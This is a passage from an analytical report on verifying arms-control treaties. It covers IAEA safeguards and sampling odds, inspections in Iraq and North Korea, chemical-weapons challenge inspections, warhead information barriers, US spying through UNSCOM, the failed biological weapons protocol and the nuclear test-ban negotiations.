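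The deadlines come from a second estimate, called conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into finished metal parts for a weapon. The IAEA assumes that the state has already built the workshops, practised with substitute materials, and made and tested the rest of the bomb. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that, under these assumptions, detection time should roughly match conversion time.

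| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same in pure compounds, such as oxides | Same | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same inside spent fuel | Same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

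Detection goals only loosely match conversion times for the materials that matter most. The IAEA (2025) reminded Iran that the agency's detection goal for a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium was one month, but the agency also estimates that a fully prepared state could finish the metal parts of a weapon in as little as a week, so discovery might come too late for other governments to respond. The margin is probably wider than the table suggests, because conversion time leaves out transport and final assembly, and few states would have everything else ready. Even so, a government worried about a rival's plutonium gains more time from a limit on the stock than from more frequent visits.

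Critics also think the quantities are too large. In the 1990s Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that the IAEA should cut them about eightfold, because a skilled designer could build a bomb with much less material than a first-generation bomb contained. A lower threshold would be safer but expensive. In the reprocessing plant described above, the measurement error would hide 80 significant quantities instead of ten.

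### Checking some items instead of all

Sampling is one reason the IAEA can cover more than 1,300 facilities and other locations on a small budget. Suppose a store holds N items, the operator has replaced r of them with fakes, and inspectors test n chosen at random. Any particular fake escapes with probability 1 − n/N. The chance that all r escape is roughly that number multiplied by itself r times, so the chance of finding at least one fake is about

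1 − (1 − n/N)^r

If 10 of 300 items are fake and inspectors test 30 at random, their chance of finding at least one fake is about 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. The exact figure is 66%, because inspectors never test the same item twice.

The significant quantity determines r. If each item holds 0.8 kg of plutonium, a cheat needs ten of them to collect 8 kg. If each holds 4 kg, he needs only two, and the same 30 tests would catch him 19% of the time. Inspectors therefore have to test a larger share when each item holds a lot of material. To raise the chance of detection from 65% to 95% in the first example, they would have to test 78 items instead of 30.

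Repeated visits help if the fakes stay in place. Three visits, each with a new random selection, would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one fake. But if the visits are a month apart, the last comes well after the one-month deadline for separated plutonium.

The formula assumes that a test always detects a fake. If it does so only half the time, the chance of detection in the first example falls from 65% to 40%. The formula also assumes that the host cannot predict which items the inspectors will choose, or swap them during the visit. N must also be the true number of items. Material in an undeclared building is not on the list, so inspectors could test every item in the store and still miss it.

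### What Iraq hid, and what changed afterwards

Iraq exploited that last weakness. Before 1991 the IAEA regularly inspected the declared reactors and fuel at Tuwaitha, the country's main nuclear centre, and found nothing seriously wrong. After the Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers from the UN Security Council discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Iraq had done some of the research at Tuwaitha, in buildings close to the ones inspectors visited, and had built a production plant at an undeclared site, Tarmiya.

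In 1993 Time's *Bomb Brigades* described the episode as the IAEA's failure to notice what Saddam Hussein was doing. The result was a failure, but the inspectors had mostly done the job governments gave them. Although the IAEA already had formal authority to verify that a declaration was complete, in practice its inspectors went to agreed points in declared facilities and checked the accounts there.

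Iraq also came close to testing the detection deadlines. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash effort to make a single bomb from the highly enriched uranium in its inspected reactor fuel. The Gulf War interrupted the work, and Iraq admitted to the plan only in 1995. With accurate accounts, inspectors would have discovered the missing uranium at their next inspection, but that might have been too late to stop Iraq from making the bomb.

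In 1993 the IAEA began a review called Programme 93+2. Some of the resulting measures, such as earlier submission of design information, needed no new authority. The rest required governments' consent, and in 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol that states could choose to sign. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) consider the changes since 1991 the most significant in the history of safeguards, because they changed how inspectors understood their job.

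Besides declaring its nuclear material, a state with an Additional Protocol describes every building on each nuclear site, its uranium mines, its research on the nuclear fuel cycle, its factories for items such as centrifuge parts, and its trade in sensitive equipment. Inspectors can then look for inconsistencies. For example, if a state makes centrifuge parts but has no declared enrichment plant, the IAEA has a reason to ask where the parts went.

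Inspectors may visit any place on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there for another inspection. Elsewhere, they may ask to visit declared locations to resolve a question, or to take environmental samples at a place they choose. To take these samples, inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth, and laboratories examine the dust. Handling uranium or plutonium scatters particles that are hard to remove completely, so evidence can remain after a plant's owners have taken out the machines. The isotopes in the particles can show how highly enriched the uranium was.

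The protocol would very likely have exposed Iraq's work at Tuwaitha, since inspectors could have entered the neighbouring buildings with two hours' warning. It is less clear whether it would have exposed Tarmiya, because somebody would first have had to give the IAEA a reason to go there. The protocol also does not give inspectors an unlimited right of access. If a state says it cannot admit them to a location outside those it has declared, it may offer samples from nearby or satisfy them by other means. States may also limit what inspectors see to protect secrets, an arrangement called managed access.

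Adopting an Additional Protocol is voluntary, and by June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had one in force. At the end of 2023, those without one included Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Syria. The IAEA acknowledges that it cannot give credible assurance that such states have no hidden programme.

The IAEA now also plans its work around how a particular state might get a bomb. Its analysts list the plausible routes, such as diverting spent fuel and reprocessing it in a secret plant, and estimate how long each would take. Routes of two years or less count as "near term", and the IAEA focuses most on short routes that involve sensitive material. The IAEA reports that the number of field activities stayed the same or fell in almost every state where it has applied the latest version of this method. The method is a sensible use of a tight budget, but the IAEA's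 conclusions now depend more on analysts' judgement, which a suspicious government will find harder to check than a count of fuel rods.

### North Korea refuses a special inspection

The IAEA had one stronger power even before 1997. If its information about a state is inadequate, it can demand a special inspection, which may include places the state has not declared. This power was tested in 1993, when the IAEA demanded a special inspection in North Korea.

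North Korea had told the IAEA that it had separated only about 90 grams of plutonium, in a single operation. Samples from the plant suggested it had separated plutonium several times and had more than it admitted. American satellite images also showed two structures that looked like nuclear waste stores, which North Korea had left out of its declaration and tried to disguise, partly by planting trees. Analysis of the waste could have shown how much plutonium it had made.

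The IAEA first tried an informal visit, which it recorded at the time as seeming "less dramatic than a special inspection". It had never carried out a special inspection at an undeclared site. A delegation went to Pyongyang in January 1993 without success, and on 9 February the director general, Hans Blix, formally requested access. According to the IAEA, North Korea agreed to keep discussing the inconsistencies but would not open the two sites, which it described as military. The IAEA's board backed Blix on 25 February. North Korea then announced that it would leave the NPT, and the board backed Blix again on 18 March. On 1 April the board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement, as recorded in the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993).

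The special inspection failed to collect evidence, since inspectors never took the samples, but it did force a decision. For months the dispute had been about isotopes and bookkeeping, and North Korea could always offer another explanation. Seven weeks after the formal request, governments had a refusal that anyone could understand and an official finding against the state. The accounting had also worked, since laboratory analysis of a few earlier samples had exposed a false declaration. But the outcome also shows how much any right of access depends on the host state. The IAEA has carried out no verification in North Korea since April 2009.

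### Challenge inspections, which nobody has requested

The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention wanted a stronger right of access, and they gave it to governments. Routine work under the convention resembles safeguards, in that states declare certain chemicals and the plants that handle them, and OPCW inspectors visit to check the declarations. The OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* describes these visits as cooperative events. Before the Covid-19 pandemic, the OPCW inspected 241 industrial sites a year, about one in twenty of those liable to inspection, on a total budget of around €70 million. In 2023 it finished overseeing the destruction of members' declared stockpiles, so industry now makes up more of its routine work.

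Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection of any site, declared or not, at the request of another party. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research institute, calls the right to request one a key element of the convention's verification system. The host has no right to refuse, although a large majority of the OPCW's executive council can stop a request.

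The timetable runs as follows:

- The host receives at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands.
- If the host objects to the boundary that the requesting state has drawn around the site, it proposes a wider one, and must bring the team to that line within 36 hours of landing.
- The two sides then have up to 72 hours to agree on a final boundary. If they cannot agree, the host's version stands.
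- Inspectors must get inside within 108 hours of landing, and may stay for 84 hours unless the host agrees to an extension.

In the slowest case, five days pass between the notice and the first step inside. A host could shred documents and scrub floors in that time. Removing heavy equipment would be riskier, because the host must log vehicles leaving the site and inspectors at the boundary can check the traffic. The three rights of access compare as follows:

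| | Special inspection | Access under the Additional Protocol | Challenge inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The IAEA | The IAEA | Any member state, through the OPCW |
| Where | Beyond the routine locations, including undeclared sites | Anywhere on a nuclear site; other places under conditions | Any site |
| Notice | As soon as possible after consulting the state | 24 hours, or 2 hours during another visit | 12 hours before landing |
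| Time limit inside | None fixed | None fixed | 84 hours |
| Record | North Korea refused in 1993 | Regular use | No request since 1997 |

In 2018, governments suspected chemical weapons use in Douma and Salisbury, but neither case led to a challenge inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) reports that a Syrian helicopter dropped a gas cylinder on a residential building in Douma on 7 April, killing about 43 people and injuring more than 500. A month earlier, Britain had accused Russia of using a nerve agent in Salisbury.

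The most likely explanation is that a request is a bad bet for the government that makes it. Suppose it is 80% sure that a rival is cheating and 50% sure that it has named the right site, and that inspectors would find evidence there 70% of the time. The chance of success is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 28%. In the other 72% of cases the inspectors find no evidence, and the rival can claim that they have cleared it. The accuser may also have revealed something about its intelligence sources and prompted a request against one of its own laboratories. Governments also have quieter options. The convention lets a state ask another to explain itself, and in Syria the OPCW used a fact-finding mission, created in 2014, that could investigate attacks without any government invoking the challenge procedure.

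Defenders of the procedure can reply that it may deter states even if no one uses it. A state planning a secret factory has to assume that inspectors could arrive within days, which makes the factory more expensive to hide and perhaps not worth building. The procedure may well have deterred states in this way, but the record would not show a factory that was never built.

The argument can still be partly tested. The chance of exposure is the chance that somebody requests an inspection multiplied by the chance that the inspectors then find something. If inspectors would succeed 80% of the time but governments would request an inspection in only one suspicious case in twenty, the chance of exposure is 4%, compared with the just over one third needed for deterrence in the earlier example with the heavier penalty. However good the inspectors are, every suspicious case that passes without a request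 gives a potential cheat reason to lower his estimate of the chance of exposure.

Syria is the clearest evidence against the claim that the threat of a challenge inspection deters violations. Once it joined the convention in 2013, any other member could have demanded access to any site there, but this did not persuade Syria to declare everything. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might have had links to his chemical weapons programme, far more than he had declared. The gas attacks are weaker evidence, because challenge inspections exist mainly to find hidden production and stocks, and investigators have other ways to establish that somebody used a weapon. A government at war may also be unusually hard to deter.

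The Arms Control Association (2021) has urged members to set a precedent for challenge inspections. The first request would be the hardest because everyone would read it as an accusation. A request to inspect an ordinary site in a friendly country would carry less stigma and would show potential cheats that the procedure works. Access under the Additional Protocol avoids most of this problem because the IAEA uses it regularly in states that nobody suspects, so other states can infer very little about the host from a visit.

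## Guarding secrets from inspectors and inspection from spies

A government that admits inspectors must still decide what they may see. Some secrets have nothing to do with the treaty, such as a company's recipe for a pesticide. Others lie in the object being inspected, since a close look at a nuclear warhead could teach inspectors how to build one. Some of the inspectors, or the people who supply their equipment, may also be working for the government's enemies.

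### Managed access in a chemical plant

Suppose a government suspects that a pesticide factory in a rival country is making nerve agent and requests a challenge inspection. The factory uses a secret catalyst and shares its site with a military communications room. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, as published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires the host to allow "the greatest degree of access" but lets it take steps to protect national security. The host and the inspectors negotiate on the spot how much the team will see in each building. No citizen of the accusing or the accused state may join the team.

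The host may clear papers from desks, cover equipment with shrouds, log off computers and, in exceptional cases, admit only one inspector to part of the site. It may also limit chemical analysis to checking whether a sample contains chemicals on the treaty's lists or their breakdown products. The OPCW's instruments can compare a sample with a library of these chemicals and report only the matches, so inspectors need not learn what else is in the sample, such as a catalyst.

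In exchange, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has covered is unrelated to the alleged violation. It might lift a corner of a shroud to show that the object underneath is a computer cabinet and not a reaction vessel, or let inspectors look into the communications room from the doorway. The inspectors may gather only facts relevant to the accusation, and may not keep anything that turns out to be irrelevant. For example, they can ask where the factory's phosphorus compounds went, but not what its customers pay.

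If a site is too sensitive to open completely, the host can offer random selective access, in which inspectors choose a fixed number of buildings to enter. With 20 buildings and five visits, 15 buildings stay closed, but the host cannot know in advance which 15. Inspectors who choose at random have a 25% chance of entering the one building that contains an illegal workshop. If the illegal work occupies three buildings, they have a 60% chance of entering at least one. They can improve these odds by first sampling air, soil and waste water around the perimeter.

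Each of these protections could also help a cheat. The Novichok nerve agents, one of which poisoned people in Salisbury in 2018, were not on the treaty's lists until 2020, so an analysis limited to listed chemicals could have missed them. People leaving the site and their private cars are exempt from search. Shrouds that protect an honest host's secret catalyst could also hide evidence of a violation.

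Nobody has ever requested a challenge inspection, so the evidence on managed access comes from practice runs and routine visits. That evidence is fairly encouraging about whether sites can protect their secrets. *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) quotes the American negotiator Donald Mahley, who testified to Congress in September 2000 that chemical inspections of American military and commercial sites had so far not sacrificed sensitive information. There is much less evidence on whether inspectors could catch a determined cheat who was using the same protections.

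### Measuring a warhead without learning its design

A shroud does not help when inspectors need to identify the object under it. If two countries agreed to dismantle warheads, each would want proof that the other was taking apart real ones. The UK government (2010) expected that inspectors would ask for access to highly sensitive weapon components, and that the host would have to manage this access carefully. A radiation detector can identify plutonium through a container wall, but its full readings also contain clues to the weapon's composition and design. The NPT forbids nuclear-weapon states from helping other countries build a bomb, so they could not share such readings with every inspector even if they wanted to.

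The usual solution is an information barrier, a sealed instrument that takes the sensitive measurement and displays only the answer to an agreed question. A typical instrument checks whether the object contains plutonium, whether the plutonium is weapons grade, and whether there is more than an agreed amount. It shows a green light if all three answers are yes and a red light otherwise, then erases the readings.

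Both the host and the inspectors have to trust the machine. The host fears that it secretly stores or transmits the readings, and the inspectors fear that someone has rigged it to show a false pass. Whichever side supplies the machine, the other will want to take it apart before it is used, and whoever last handles it in private could tamper with it. The host is also unlikely to let a machine that has measured a real warhead leave the site.

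Random choice can ease this problem. Suppose the host builds ten identical machines, and the inspectors pick one at random for the measurement and take the other nine home to dismantle. If the host has rigged two or more, the inspectors will take home at least one rigged machine. If it has rigged only one, the inspectors have a one in ten chance of using that machine for the measurement. However, this assumes that dismantling reveals the tampering, and a hostile circuit in a modern chip can be extremely hard to find. Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser of Princeton University therefore built an information barrier using a processor from the 1970s. Its parts are large enough to examine under a microscope, and its designers are very unlikely to have planned to cheat on a future arms treaty.

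Joint trials have shown that the measurement is feasible but have not settled whether both sides can trust it. In August 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos measured a real plutonium weapon component in front of Russian specialists, who saw only the lights displaying the result. This protected the secrets, but the visitors still needed a way to confirm that the lights reflected the measurement. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such systems together from 1996 to 2002 but never put one into use. Britain and Norway began a project in 2007 and designed an information barrier together, so that each side understood its parts. In their 2009 exercise, Norway played the nuclear-armed host and Britain the inspector, with radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium.

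Even if a machine of this kind works exactly as claimed, it shows only that a container holds weapons-grade plutonium, so a cheat could present a lump of plutonium and keep the warhead. To rule this out, inspectors could compare each object with a reference warhead picked from a deployed missile. In 2014 Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to do this without recording any secret. Inspectors would fire neutrons through the object at a bank of detectors, each of which the host had loaded beforehand with a hidden count. If a real warhead should add 300 counts at one detector, the host loads that detector with 700, and sets the others to reach the same total of 1,000. A genuine warhead then makes every detector show 1,000, so the inspectors learn nothing about its design. A fake that lets 450 neutrons through to the first detector would produce a count of 1,150 there.

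To prevent the host from loading the detectors to suit a fake, the host must prepare two sets, and the inspectors decide at random which set goes with the reference warhead and which with the object under test. In each round, a false set has a 50% chance of being paired with the wrong object, so a cheating host has only about a 3% chance of escaping detection over five rounds. A team including Glaser and Goldston tested the principle in 2016 on metal cubes, a much easier test than one on warheads in a hostile country. Researchers have since proposed similar checks for AI computation.

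It is easier to verify that warheads are absent. UNIDIR's *Menzingen Verification Experiment* (2023) describes a trial of an agreement under which states would remove nuclear weapons from storage sites near the aircraft or missiles that carry them. An empty store has no warhead design to protect, so the host can allow more open measurements. But such an agreement would not reveal how many warheads the host keeps elsewhere.

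### How the United States used UNSCOM to spy on Iraq

UNSCOM, the UN inspectorate in Iraq, had the opposite problem. Its inspectors had very wide access, and one of the governments supporting them used that access to spy.

The Security Council gave UNSCOM no intelligence service and little staff of its own. More than 40 countries assisted it, according to RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999), and governments lent it most of its experts. Iraq was hiding weapons and documents, so inspectors needed to know where to look. Their success had always depended on intelligence, such as a defector's tip or a satellite photograph, according to the Washington Post's *Nuclear Needles in an Iraqi Haystack* (1992). Only governments, chiefly the United States, could supply most of this intelligence.

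In the mid-1990s UNSCOM began listening to Iraqi radio traffic to learn how officials were hiding weapons. Lippman and Gellman (1999), in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM*, reported that the United States used this operation to monitor the coded communications of Saddam Hussein's innermost security forces, on and off, for nearly three years. UNSCOM's leaders knew about the operation. American officials called any intelligence they gained from it on subjects other than concealment a byproduct.

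UNSCOM's leaders apparently did not know about a second operation. UNSCOM had cameras at more than 300 Iraqi sites, and until 1996 inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. In March of that year, with Iraq's consent, it began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through relay stations. Gellman (1999) reported in *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N* that the American technicians who installed the relays were intelligence operatives, and that they had hidden antennas in them to intercept Iraqi military communications. The messages concerned ordinary infantry and armoured units, and one inspector told him that UNSCOM had no interest in the troop rotations of an Iraqi army corps.

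According to Gellman, the United States did not tell Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM, or his Australian successor, Richard Butler, about the operation, though the CIA informed their American deputy. Officials had considered the damage that discovery would do to international arms control and judged the risk worth taking. They wanted their own source because UNSCOM might not keep operating as it had.

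The evidence for the second operation is good but not conclusive. Gellman relied on anonymous government employees and on documents describing the operation. Ekeus doubted the story because Iraqi technicians often dismantled the relay stations and should have noticed the antennas. But Gellman also reported that UNSCOM's technicians had detected unexplained radio bursts when American U-2 spy planes flew over. American spokesmen had earlier denied placing agents on UN teams, but they declined to repeat any categorical denial. In CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, a White House spokesman acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence but would not comment on whether UNSCOM knew.

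Inspections had already collapsed weeks before the revelations. Iraq had restricted them from August 1998, and in December Butler reported that it was still obstructing his teams. As FAIR recounts, he then withdrew the inspectors for their safety, and American and British aircraft bombed Iraq. Iraq refused to let the inspectors back. The newspaper reports, which began in January 1999, made a return much harder because they confirmed part of what Iraq had been alleging for years. The Arms Control Association thought the reports might have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility. Butler said privately that, if they were true, he and Ekeus had been "played for suckers". Iran has since accused the IAEA's inspectors of leaking secrets.

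The decision may have made sense for the United States, which gained the intelligence while every government that relies on inspectors shared the loss of trust. Any country with good spies faces the same temptation, so a promise not to misuse an inspectorate offers little assurance unless the inspectorate can protect itself.

The Security Council tried to provide that protection when it replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC in December 1999. The Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* reports that a UN panel advised using UN employees instead of experts on loan wherever possible. UNMOVIC's inspectors accordingly worked for the UN, which paid them out of Iraqi oil revenue. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to trade information for it, and UNMOVIC bought its own commercial satellite images.

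UNMOVIC worked in Iraq from November 2002 until just before the American-led invasion in March 2003. It carried out more than 700 inspections and found no evidence that Iraq had revived its banned programmes. The new rules probably removed the easiest way to place spies on the teams, but UNMOVIC still depended on governments for tips about hidden sites, and Blix complained that the tips were poor. UNMOVIC's independence also did not persuade the United States to wait for its findings.

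### Why the biological weapons protocol failed

Governments never agreed to admit inspectors for biological weapons. In 1995 members of the 1972 convention began negotiating a protocol that would have required them to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories. A new organisation would have visited some of these at random and investigated suspected violations. More than 50 of about 55 participating countries backed the chairman's draft as the basis for a final decision. But on 25 July 2001 Mahley announced that the United States would not accept it, even with changes.

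In the speech published as USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), Mahley complained that inspections under the protocol would find too little and expose too much. He said that thousands of American facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, could be relevant to biological weapons. A chemical weapons plant needs recognisable equipment to handle toxic and corrosive ingredients, whereas almost any sizeable biological laboratory could switch to weapons work. Inspectors would see a small sample of an incomplete list of facilities, mostly in countries unlikely to be cheating. American officials had also concluded that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce accurate or complete information.

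Mahley argued that biodefence, or defence against biological attack, made the problem worse. A cheat could hide a weapons programme in any biodefence work that states were allowed to leave undeclared, but declaring all of it would reveal too much about their defences. Companies had a similar worry, because the layout of a production line can reveal how efficient it is, and its capacity can reveal the size of the market. Mahley thought managed access would not fully protect them, since a company that covered its equipment might face false accusations that it could refute only by giving up the secret.

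Pearson, a former head of Britain's chemical and biological defence establishment, and his co-authors replied point by point. The draft covered only the most relevant facilities, and surveys suggested that Canada had 30 to 50 of these and Italy about 40. No country would receive more than seven random visits a year, each by at most four people for at most two days. By comparison, the US Food and Drug Administration made about 22,000 inspections a year. Governments had also reported on 11 practice visits, to sites including an Iranian vaccine plant and biodefence laboratories in Spain and Australia, and Pearson and his colleagues concluded that the risk to secrets was minimal. Mahley himself had told Congress in 2000 that he was confident of protecting biological sites as well as chemical ones.

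These replies are convincing about commercial secrets but less so about biodefence, because only two of the practice visits went to biodefence sites and neither site was American. Six weeks after Mahley's speech, *The New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercial parts. American officials called the projects defensive. Even if they were, inspectors could easily have mistaken them for offensive work, which gave Washington a strong reason to keep inspectors out.

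Mahley had the better argument on detection. Pearson and colleagues assumed 2,500 declared facilities worldwide, of which inspectors would visit 3.6% a year. A given laboratory would then have about a 31% chance of receiving at least one random visit in ten years, and a government making weapons could leave the laboratory off its list. The protocol also provided for investigations on request, but these might have gone unused, like challenge inspections. Pearson and colleagues replied that the random visits were meant to build confidence and keep declarations consistent, not to catch cheats, and that the alternative was a convention with only patchy, voluntary reports. They were right that the protocol would have been better than nothing for a government that wanted more information about its neighbours, but it would have done little to show whether a determined rival was making weapons.

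The talks might have failed even if Mahley had stayed silent. Some other countries wanted to end the export controls that suppliers of biological equipment coordinate among themselves, and Washington would never have accepted that.

Members returned to verification in 2022, when they set up a working group that decides by consensus. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that by the end of August they had provisionally agreed on 93.5% of a draft report. The draft would create a scientific advisory body, a mechanism for technical cooperation and another working group to discuss verification, but no inspectorate. Delegates still disagree about whether any later arrangements could be legally binding, and the United States has raised questions about this. Russia and Iran have objected to parts of the draft. The group's final session runs from 7 to 11 December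 2026, before a review conference in 2027.

American officials have meanwhile taken an interest in AI. UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025) lists Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary for arms control, as the main speaker at a Geneva event on how AI could strengthen the convention and its verification. AI might help analysts decide which laboratories deserve a closer look, but states would still have to let inspectors in.

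### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil dealt with the fear of foreign inspectors by inspecting each other's nuclear plants. In 1991 they created ABACC, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials, to carry out the inspections. Most of the inspectors work for their own country's nuclear organisations and join ABACC for particular missions. The IAEA also applies safeguards in both countries under a four-party agreement in force since 1994.

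Experts on loan from governments helped ruin UNSCOM, but they have served ABACC well, partly because the arrangement is reciprocal. If Argentina used an inspection to spy, Brazil could do the same or shut Argentine inspectors out. Iraq, by contrast, could not send inspectors to the United States. The Argentine and Brazilian programmes were also similar in size, so each country had about as much to reveal as the other, and their engineers knew what to look for.

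Argentina and Brazil had both secretly developed uranium enrichment outside safeguards, but neither had a bomb. Civilian governments replaced military ones in Argentina in 1983 and Brazil in 1985, and both wanted more control over what their armed forces were doing. The presidents then visited each other's enrichment plants in 1987 and 1988. This fits Vaynman's finding that political upheaval can make monitoring agreements possible, but it also means that much of the trust predated ABACC. The agency probably made the new relationship last longer, but there is little sign that it could have created one between enemies.

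Mutual inspection is common in agreements between two countries. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) examined 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements and found that the parties inspected each other in 58 of the 61 bilateral ones. International bodies accounted for only 21% of the mechanisms but nine of the 13 that involved challenge inspections. Governments may prefer a third party when an inspection amounts to an accusation, though 13 cases are too few to be sure.

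An outsider also has reason to worry that two friendly neighbours will overlook each other's violations, which is why the IAEA's parallel inspections matter. But in 2004 Brazil refused to let IAEA inspectors see the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant, saying it had to protect their design. Brazil and the IAEA agreed to keep the machines largely hidden while inspectors checked the pipes and measured the uranium going in and out.

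Brazil is building a nuclear-powered submarine, which will be harder to inspect because neither Argentine nor international inspectors can freely enter a warship. In 2022 Brazil opened talks with the IAEA on how to account for the fuel once it is on board.

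## Who can order, block or staff an inspection

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union argued for nearly five years over who should decide to send inspectors while they negotiated a ban on nuclear tests. The talks opened in Geneva in October 1958, and for a time the three countries came close to agreeing on an international inspectorate.

### The veto in the test ban talks

In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides recommended a network of 160 to 170 listening posts, and diplomats then had to decide who would run it. Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, calculate that the Western plan needed about 10,000 people for the posts on land, more than twice the staff of the UN Secretariat. Under that plan, none of the technical staff could be citizens of the host country, and inspectors would go without a vote if the instruments recorded an event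 that nobody could identify as natural. Under the Soviet plan, Soviet citizens would run the posts on Soviet soil while one or two foreigners watched, and every inspection would need the consent of all three powers.

In January 1959 the Soviet delegation listed seven kinds of decision that any of the three powers could veto, including sending inspectors, hiring senior staff and spending money. Baruch had treated the veto as a matter of principle in 1946, but this time Western negotiators bargained over the list item by item. They accepted a veto on some decisions, such as choosing the chief administrator, and settled others in the treaty so that nobody would have to vote on them later. By late November the Soviet Union had dropped, or offered to drop in return for concessions, almost every item except the budget.

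The most useful of these trades would have replaced the Soviet veto over single inspections with an annual quota. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, had suggested the quota, and Khrushchev took up the idea in April 1959. If an event met agreed criteria, the other side could demand an inspection without a vote, up to a fixed number each year. The Soviet Union would therefore know in advance the most inspections it might have to accept. Later treaties between Washington and Moscow also set annual quotas. New START, signed in 2010, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year.

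The two sides also disagreed about seats on the control commission. The West proposed three Western members, two Soviet-bloc members and two uncommitted ones. A simple majority was four, so the West would need one uncommitted vote to win, and the Soviet Union would need both to stop it. The Soviet Union wanted three members for each side and one uncommitted country, which would have decided every dispute. In 1961 they settled on four members for each side and three uncommitted ones, so either side needed two of the uncommitted members for a majority.

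### What seismology could and could not settle

A seismograph can record an underground explosion from far away, but an earthquake can leave a similar trace. The direction in which the ground first moves can help tell them apart. An explosion pushes the ground outwards on all sides, while an earthquake pushes it outwards in some directions and pulls it inwards in others. The scientists of 1958 had relied partly on this method, but they extrapolated their estimates for underground tests from a single explosion.

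In January 1959 the American delegation reported that new tests in Nevada had shown the method to be less reliable. There were also about twice as many earthquakes of a given size as the scientists had assumed, so the planned network could identify explosions only above roughly 20 kilotons, not 5. The American physicist Albert Latter then calculated that a cheat could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Daley notes that the effect was real but its practical importance depended on the geology and on whether the cheat could hide other signs. Opponents of a ban assumed conditions that favoured the cheat, while supporters stressed the difficulties.

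The Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, refused to reopen the scientists' conclusions and accused the Americans of wanting ten times as many inspections. His suspicion was understandable, because under the Western plan more unidentified events meant more inspectors on Soviet soil, and new research could therefore change the terms after everyone had signed. Jacobson and Stein think Moscow would have been very unlikely to accept a treaty that started with 20 inspections a year and might later require several hundred. A quota removed that risk but left the Americans unable to inspect some unidentified events.

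Seismology could thus clear many events as earthquakes, but proof of an underground explosion required a visit. The number of visits needed depended on how far the instruments could narrow the search. If they reduced a year's events to the ten most suspicious, and inspectors who visited the right place found proof half the time, seven inspections would have a 35% chance of exposing a single secret test, and three would have a 15% chance. If there were three secret tests, the chances of exposing at least one would be about 74% and 40%. But if the instruments left 100 suspicious events, neither quota would have much chance of exposing a single test.

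### Khrushchev's three-headed administration

By mid-1960 the two sides had agreed that one administrator, probably from an uncommitted country, would manage the system with five deputies. On 21 March 1961 Tsarapkin withdrew Soviet support for this plan and proposed a council of three instead, one from each bloc and one from the uncommitted countries, who would have to act unanimously. Khrushchev argued that no person is neutral. He had made the same demand for the UN Secretariat in September 1960, after a quarrel with Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld over the Congo, as Time reported. Diplomats called the idea the troika, after the Russian carriage drawn by three horses.

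John McCloy, President Kennedy's disarmament adviser, wrote in a memorandum reproduced in the State Department's *Airgram From the Department of State* (1961) that the troika would in effect nullify independent inspection. The British delegate, Sir Michael Wright, called it "an act of international sabotage", according to Time. Khrushchev did not back down. The American embassy reported in the State Department's *Telegram 2888 from Moscow, May 24* that he said the control posts would merely be spying organisations, and that he would accept any controls once the West accepted his proposals for general disarmament.

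Khrushchev had reason to doubt that an administrator would be neutral. An administrator has to judge whether a signal meets the criteria and whether a host is stalling, and the Soviet Union had often been outvoted in bodies that called themselves impartial. UNSCOM later showed that even an honest chief may not know whom his technicians work for. But the troika would have restored a veto over every daily decision, including those that the quota had shielded from political dispute.

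Jacobson and Stein are not certain why Moscow changed its position. The Soviet Union was probably already preparing the large series of tests it announced at the end of August 1961, so it may have wanted the talks to stall. In November it proposed a treaty that relied entirely on each country's own instruments.

### Three inspections against seven

Bargaining over the number of inspections resumed after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The West had already cut its demand from 20 inspections a year to 17 and then 12, according to Time's *Russia*. It cut the demand again to between eight and ten, and in February 1963 to seven, partly because instruments had improved. By 1963 American officials thought they could detect Soviet underground tests from outside the country about as well as they had once expected to with many stations inside it.

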